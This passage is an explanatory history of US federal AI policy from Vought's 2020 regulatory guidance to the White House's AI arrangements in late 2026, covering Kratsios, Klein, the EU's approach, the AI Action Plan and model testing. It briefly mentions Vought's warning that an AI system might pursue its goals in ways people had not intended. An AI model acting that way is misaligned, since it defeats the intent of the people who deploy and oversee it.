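4. **Risk assessment and management:** decide which risks are acceptable instead of trying to remove them all.
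5. **Benefits and costs:** compare AI with whatever it would replace, and consider who gains and who loses.
6. **Flexibility:** set goals for performance and avoid dictating technical designs.
7. **Fairness and non-discrimination:** ask whether a system would produce more or less discrimination than the existing process.
8. **Disclosure and transparency:** consider telling people when they are dealing with AI, but check first whether existing rules are enough.
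9. **Safety and security:** think about failures and attacks from design through to everyday use.
10. **Interagency coordination:** share experience, and consult other agencies that a rule would affect.

These principles are broad enough to support many different decisions, but the procedure Vought attached to them was more restrictive. An agency first had to identify a problem and, as the 2016 report had advised, check whether existing rules, including state and local ones, dealt with it. If they did, or if the costs of a new rule would exceed its benefits, the agency could do nothing or choose a non-regulatory option. It could publish advice for an industry, run a pilot project with exemptions from existing rules, or rely on voluntary standards and frameworks. An agency should propose a rule only if it still saw a need for regulation, and should include estimates of the costs and benefits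 of each alternative.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a decision of this kind before the guidance existed, when in April 2018 it approved the first AI device for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a major cause of blindness. The device allowed family doctors to screen patients without an eye specialist. A year later the FDA proposed a way to oversee medical software that keeps changing as it learns from new cases.

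Under Vought's test, the FDA would start with the problem that software that was safe when approved might behave differently a year later. Existing law already requires medical devices to be safe and effective, but a full review of every change could delay improvements. The FDA would therefore consider other options, such as advice on which changes a company could make by itself, or a pilot project with a few companies. If it still wanted a new rule, it would have to compare the software with the care patients would otherwise receive.

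Suppose 100 of a clinic's patients have the disease, but only 50 see a specialist, who detects 90 per cent of cases and so finds 45. A program that checks everyone at the clinic and detects 80 per cent of cases would find 80. Vought's guidance would favour allowing the program, even though it is less accurate than the specialist. If all 100 patients already saw the specialist, who would find 90 of them, replacing those visits with the program would mean 10 more missed cases. A full comparison would also count the healthy people each method wrongly flags.

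This is a sensible way to judge a product when doctors can measure the alternative. It works less well for products such as hiring software, where rejected applicants may never learn that a program scored them. A regulator that needs evidence of harm to justify any rule may be unable to get that evidence without first requiring disclosure.

Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* praised the guidance's reasonable scope and its understanding of AI, but worried about its long-term effect on regulation. That worry had grounds, because Vought told agencies to avoid precautionary rules that set an "impossibly high standard" and suggested that they could sometimes use their powers against inconsistent or burdensome state laws.

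The final text was a little more open to regulation than the draft Vought (2020) had published in January. He added that narrow, evidence-based rules could help American companies compete. He also dropped a sentence that expressly excluded general AI, although the guidance still focused on narrow systems. In an appendix, he warned that an AI system might pursue its goals in ways people had not intended, like the cleaning robot in the 2016 report. Vought thought existing methods of managing risk would still be useful but might need to change.

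### Europe and China

Kratsios made a similar case at a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2019, where he accused the Chinese government of using technology to censor and control its citizens, and criticised its ties to the telecoms company Huawei. He wanted European countries to side with the United States. In an article for Bloomberg in January 2020, he presented the draft principles as a way to support innovation while upholding American values.

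A month later, the review of the initiative's first year repeated the argument that democracies could best counter authoritarian uses of AI by staying ahead in innovation, and that they should avoid "heavy-handed innovation-killing models". The argument depends on regulation slowing democracies down enough to matter. Even if it did, a technical lead does not stop a democracy's own government or companies from misusing AI.

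In February 2020 the European Commission published its own proposals, with binding requirements for high-risk uses of AI, including good training data, record-keeping and human oversight, and mostly voluntary measures for other uses. Kratsios objected that two categories were too crude and that regulators should treat risk as a spectrum. His objection was reasonable, and the AI Act that the European Union adopted in 2024 has more than two levels of risk.

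The Commission also had a strong argument against relying on existing law, as the Americans preferred. A ban on discrimination protects a job applicant only if somebody can show that an employer broke it. The applicant and the regulator may be unable to show this when nobody outside the company can see how its software reached a decision. Requirements to keep records and test systems in advance would create the evidence they need. The Commission also expected clear rules to make people more willing to use AI. Vought partly agreed, writing in his first principle that regulation which reduces accidents can increase trust and help an industry grow.

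Both sides agreed that some AI needed oversight, but they disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Vought's guidance required regulators to show that a new rule was necessary, while the Commission wanted developers to show that a high-risk system met the requirements before they sold it.

### International agreements without binding rules

In his 2018 speech, Kratsios had ruled out international commitments based on fear of worst-case scenarios. In May 2019 the United States joined 41 other countries in adopting the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The principles call for AI that benefits people, respects human rights and fairness, is transparent and secure, and has someone accountable for it. They are not legally binding, so adopting them was compatible with Kratsios's position. The White House said it had led the effort, and it worked with other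 governments on similar principles for the G7 and G20.

Canada and France proposed the Global Partnership on AI, an international group of experts that would study AI and advise governments. The United States was the last G7 country to hold out, partly because the administration feared that the group would encourage restrictive regulation and duplicate the OECD's work. It agreed to join in May 2020, when Kratsios and Droegemeier led a meeting of G7 technology ministers. In *The Wall Street Journal*, Kratsios explained the change as a way for democracies to work together against China's misuse of AI. The partnership had no power to regulate, so he could support joining it while still opposing binding rules.

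### The pandemic and a second job

In March 2020 OSTP asked several organisations, including the Allen Institute for AI, Microsoft and the National Library of Medicine, to help collect research on coronaviruses. They produced CORD-19, a free collection that began with about 29,000 papers in a form that software could search and analyse. That month OSTP, the Department of Energy and IBM also set up a consortium that gave COVID-19 researchers free time on supercomputers. OSTP contributed to both projects by quickly bringing together the organisations that owned the papers and the machines.

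On 13 July 2020 Kratsios also became acting Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, the Pentagon's senior research official, while remaining US CTO. The new post put him in charge of DARPA and gave him direct authority over large research programmes, which he did not have as CTO. He held both jobs until Trump left office on 20 January 2021.

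## The empty post and its return, December 2020 to December 2026

Two measures from the last weeks of Trump's first term remained in effect after Kratsios left as US CTO: an executive order on the government's own use of AI and a law that gave OSTP a standing AI office. The office stayed open while the CTO post was empty.

### Rules and an office

Trump signed Executive Order 13960 on 3 December 2020, about two weeks after Vought's guidance on AI outside the government. The order set nine principles for the AI that civilian agencies use themselves. Their AI had to be lawful, useful enough to justify its risks, accurate, secure and understandable. Agencies also had to document how they designed and used each system, monitor it regularly, tell the public about it and make someone accountable for it.

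Each agency had to list its uses of AI every year, share the list with other agencies and publish it, leaving out classified and sensitive uses. If a system did not meet the principles, the agency had to fix it or stop using it. These inventories matter because people cannot challenge a system they don't know about. Trump gave the main responsibilities to OMB and the council of agency chief information officers, not to the US CTO.

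The National AI Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the yearly defence bill. Eleven days later, OSTP opened the National AI Initiative Office, which the White House described as the central hub for coordinating AI research and policy. The act also made the Select Committee on AI permanent and required regular updates of the research plan and a yearly count of AI spending. Only Congress can repeal the act, whereas a later president could have ended the American AI Initiative by executive order.

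The act also required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. It required NSF to set up a task force on a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers computing power and data. NSF launched a pilot of the resource in 2024, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

Lynne Parker, Kratsios's deputy and a computer scientist from the University of Tennessee, became the office's first director. She stayed on under Biden until 2022, which gave federal AI policy some continuity between two administrations that disagreed on much else.

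### How much the agencies did

In December 2022, Stanford researchers Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho published *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*. They examined Executive Orders 13859 and 13960 and the AI in Government Act of 2020, which required OMB to write guidance on how agencies should use AI. They listed each requirement in the three documents and looked for public evidence that it had been carried out.

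They could confirm fewer than 40 per cent of the requirements. Roughly half or more of the agencies had not published an inventory of their AI. The 2019 order had called for agency plans on regulating AI, and 88 per cent of the agencies they examined for such plans had not produced one.

An agency may have done some of the work without publishing it, so a lack of public evidence doesn't prove that it did nothing. That explanation is weak for the inventories, which were meant largely for the public to read. The count may even overstate what the agencies did, because a published plan could have as little content as the Department of Energy's.

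Lawrence, Cui and Ho blamed the failures on a lack of senior leadership on AI and a shortage of money and expertise. The empty CTO post fits that explanation but can't account for all the failures, because OMB had already missed deadlines while Kratsios was in office, and no US CTO could have ordered an agency to publish its inventory. Congress wrote the inventory requirement into law that same month. OMB's guidance under the 2020 act, due in September 2021, came out in March 2024.

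### AI policy without a US CTO

Biden had principal deputy CTOs but never a CTO, as FedScoop reported in *Trump's chief technology officer Ethan Klein confirmed by Senate*. The first was Alexander Macgillivray, a former general counsel of Twitter who had been a deputy CTO under Obama. Deirdre Mulligan, a Berkeley professor who works on privacy and technology policy, followed him. They could lead the CTO's staff, but neither had Senate confirmation or the senior White House rank that had given Chopra a place in the morning meetings.

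OSTP's best-known AI document of these years came from a different part of the office. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who led its science and society division, was in charge of the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which OSTP published in October 2022. It lists five protections for people affected by automated systems:

- safe and effective systems
- protection from discrimination by algorithms
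- privacy of personal data
- notice that a system is in use, and an explanation of its decisions
- a human alternative where appropriate

Under the blueprint, a person whose benefits an algorithm had stopped should learn why and be able to reach an official who could correct a mistake. But the document was not binding, so that person could not use it to win a court case. The CTO's office had led the White House's work on unfair algorithms in 2016, but in 2022 it had at most a supporting role.

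The most important decisions on AI in 2023 were made outside the CTO's office. In October, Biden signed an executive order that set out eight principles for AI and gave agencies dozens of tasks. He put his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, in charge of a new White House AI Council to oversee them. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and the order required the department to collect reports from companies training the largest ones. OMB wrote the rules for agencies. OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar, had a seat on the council and some tasks under the order, including a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA.

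Kratsios later said that fear had driven almost all of Biden's AI policy, and he accused the order of setting "weird, arbitrary limits" around testing before release. The threshold for reporting was somewhat arbitrary, because it depended on how much computing power a company used to train a model and not on what the model could do. But although the order required companies to report their safety tests to the government, they did not need permission to release a model.

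### Kratsios returns and Klein takes the post

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On 25 March the Senate voted 74 to 25 to confirm Kratsios, the last US CTO, as director of OSTP, which made him the next CTO's superior. Parker also returned, as OSTP's principal deputy director.

Trump nominated Ethan Klein that March too, but the Senate did not confirm him until 18 December. The 53–43 party-line vote covered a batch of nominees, so it is weak evidence of what senators thought of Klein himself. Klein has a doctorate in nuclear engineering from MIT and an MBA from Stanford. He advised OSTP on AI, drones and agricultural biotechnology in Trump's first term, then worked with aerospace, defence and other technology companies. Kratsios said he had worked with Klein for nearly a decade.

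In *Statement of Dr. Ethan A. Klein* (2025), Klein told the Senate Commerce Committee that OSTP should concentrate more on technology policy because private companies lead a growing share of research. He wanted the office to go beyond coordinating agencies' research and connect it with job training, infrastructure, manufacturing and supply chains. He said debate about governing new technology had sometimes "leaned too far toward restraint", and he promised to remove unnecessary barriers to innovation and keep carrying out OSTP's existing plans.

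His portfolio is wider than AI. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Ethan Klein*, an official biography, lists quantum technology, nuclear energy and biotechnology alongside it.

### Klein's case for regulating by sector

Most of Klein's documented work on AI as US CTO is public advocacy. In some of his first remarks in the post, he called for the United States to take its AI technology "across the full stack" to allies, according to Axios' *Trump's CTO pushes plan to take U.S. AI abroad* (2026). The stack means everything a country needs to run AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. In May he argued for using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, throughout scientific research. Route Fifty's *US tech official calls for 'transformational' use of AI in scientific discovery* (2026) reports his reasoning that more efficient science would help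 every other technology the administration wanted to develop.

At a 2026 industry event covered by MeriTalk, Klein opposed centralised global rules for AI and said he wanted other countries to regulate it by sector and by use, as he said the United States largely does. He also favoured performance-based rules, as Vought's guidance had. Under such rules, an aviation regulator could require a delivery drone to avoid obstacles in a standard test without specifying its cameras or software.

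Kratsios had made a similar argument to Congress. In IAPP's *How OSTP's Kratsios views future of US AI legislation, NIST's role*, he says the Food and Drug Administration should keep regulating medical AI and the Federal Aviation Administration should keep regulating drones. The 2016 report and Vought's guidance took the same approach.

A general-purpose model is harder to regulate this way. Suppose a hospital uses a model to read scans, a drone company uses the same model to plan routes, and a criminal uses it to break into a bank's network. The medical regulator can test the first use, and the aviation regulator can test the second. Neither has much reason to test the model's hacking ability, and by the time the bank's regulator sees the damage, the model is already in use.

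Klein said he did not expect other countries to copy American rules exactly. He said Kratsios wanted each country to have "tech sovereignty" and fit AI into its own policies. But in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), Kratsios also said he wants the whole world to use American technology. A country that buys the full American stack can still write its own rules for hospitals and schools, but it has less control over whether it keeps access to the models, because the American government can restrict exports.

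That happened in June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on the AI company Anthropic. The dispute led to the withdrawal of its Fable and Mythos models, and Lutnick soon discussed wider access to advanced models at the G7 summit. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described the result as effectively a licensing regime, which is very different from the light-touch, sector-by-sector system Klein was recommending abroad.

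### The work of OSTP under Kratsios

OSTP's largest AI projects since 2025 are more Kratsios's work than Klein's. The first was *America's AI Action Plan*. In January 2025 Trump told Kratsios, David Sacks and the national security adviser to write it. Sacks, an investor, was then Trump's special adviser on AI. OSTP led the work, and the public sent in more than 10,000 comments. The plan came out on 23 July, five months before Klein's confirmation.

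The plan has three parts: speeding up innovation, building data centres and the power supply they need, and exporting American AI while keeping the most advanced chips from rivals. Trump signed three related orders the same day. One set up an export programme for the Commerce and State Departments and OSTP to run. Kratsios traced the idea to his first term, when he had tried to persuade other governments to replace Huawei's equipment. He found that they often wanted a complete package with financing, which China could offer and the United States could not.

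The Action Plan gave more attention to safety than Kratsios's attacks on Biden might suggest. It recommended research on how AI systems reach their answers, how to keep them under human control and how to protect them from attack. It also called for the Commerce Department's testing centre, which Lutnick had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to examine whether advanced models could help people make biological or chemical weapons. The plan broke more clearly with Biden on discrimination, since it told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework, as well as references to misinformation and climate change.

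A December 2025 executive order directed agencies to challenge state AI laws the administration considered burdensome and told Kratsios and Sacks to draft a legislative proposal for Congress, according to Particle.news' *White House Defends AI Plan at Hill Hearing, Withholds National Framework Details*. At a House hearing in January, Democrats attacked the campaign against state and foreign regulation, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026). Kratsios would not say what the proposal would contain.

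In its *National Policy Framework* (2026), published in March, the White House asks Congress to create no new AI regulator and to override state laws that place undue burdens on AI. States could still enforce general laws against fraud, protect children and consumers, and decide where companies may build data centres. They could not regulate AI development or punish a developer because someone else used its model illegally, for example to commit fraud.

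Together, these proposals would take away states' power to regulate how companies develop the most advanced models without giving that power to a federal regulator. The framework asks Congress to make sure that national security agencies can understand such models and plan for the dangers. That would help the government anticipate threats, but it would not by itself let an agency stop a model's release.

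OSTP's other large project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up research with AI. The Energy secretary and OSTP lead its shared platform of federal data and computing, according to FedScoop's *Trump order calls for integrated AI platform led by Energy secretary, OSTP* (2025). The mission had no defined budget at first. In July 2026 Kratsios told the House that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science, with money from NSF, NASA and other agencies.

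He also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. When lawmakers asked him about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, he said he did not know the details (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). As in Trump's 2021 budget request, funding for AI was to grow while funding for science as a whole shrank. AI may make researchers more productive, but they will have fewer experiments to use it on if their laboratories lose grants.

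### Who runs AI policy in late 2026

By mid-2026, the White House's most urgent AI decisions were about how to test and control new models, and other officials were making most of them. Axios's June list of the people in charge of AI policy included neither Kratsios nor Klein. Such lists depend on anonymous sources and tend to name whoever is handling the latest crisis, but Trump's appointments that autumn followed the same pattern.

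On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general. The officials named as members in reports by the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) and by Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, all came from outside OSTP. They included Vice President JD Vance and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Several other officials outside OSTP also have a large part in AI policy:

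| Official | Post | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Co-chair of the Force; consults industry |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Member of the Force; favours some oversight of new models |
| Emil Michael | Pentagon chief technology officer | Member of the Force; wary of new regulation |
| Howard Lutnick | Commerce secretary | Controls exports; his department manages voluntary reviews of new models |
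| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | Works on the security risks of advanced models |
| Ryan Baasch | National Economic Council official | Promotes federal limits on state AI laws |

The Force has 120 days to do its work, until about the start of February 2027. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that its members must reconcile officials who want some oversight with others who fear that regulation would slow development and protect the biggest companies from competition. Kupor told Curi that fixed legislation could quickly become obsolete, and that one possible outcome was to divide AI regulation among existing agencies. If the Force recommends that, it will have adopted the position of Klein, who is not one of its leaders.

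Kratsios has gained influence in one area, the testing of advanced models. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre with him about six months earlier. Three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House and report to the two men. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The arrangement would take OSTP's director well beyond giving advice, into a role in running a testing body.

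Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress test results to please technology companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Others think a closer connection with the president could bring the centre more attention and money, both of which it needs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

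The centre already had little independence, because it answered to Lutnick, a political appointee whose department promotes exports of American AI. Kratsios has the same conflict of interest, since he would help oversee tests of products that he wants other countries to buy. Publishing the test results would be a better safeguard than moving the staff back, because outside experts could then question the findings. But the centre had stopped publishing its reports by August, when members of Congress began asking why.

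Kratsios also has a formal role in advising on AI's risks. Trump has asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on them. The council's founding order, in the Federal Register (2025), makes the president's science adviser one of its chairs. It also lets the science adviser add the US CTO as a member but does not require it.

Trump's arrangements were still changing at the end of the year. The Force was to report to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who had been coordinating the departments involved in AI. Wiles has since left that post. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the search for a new way to coordinate the departments.
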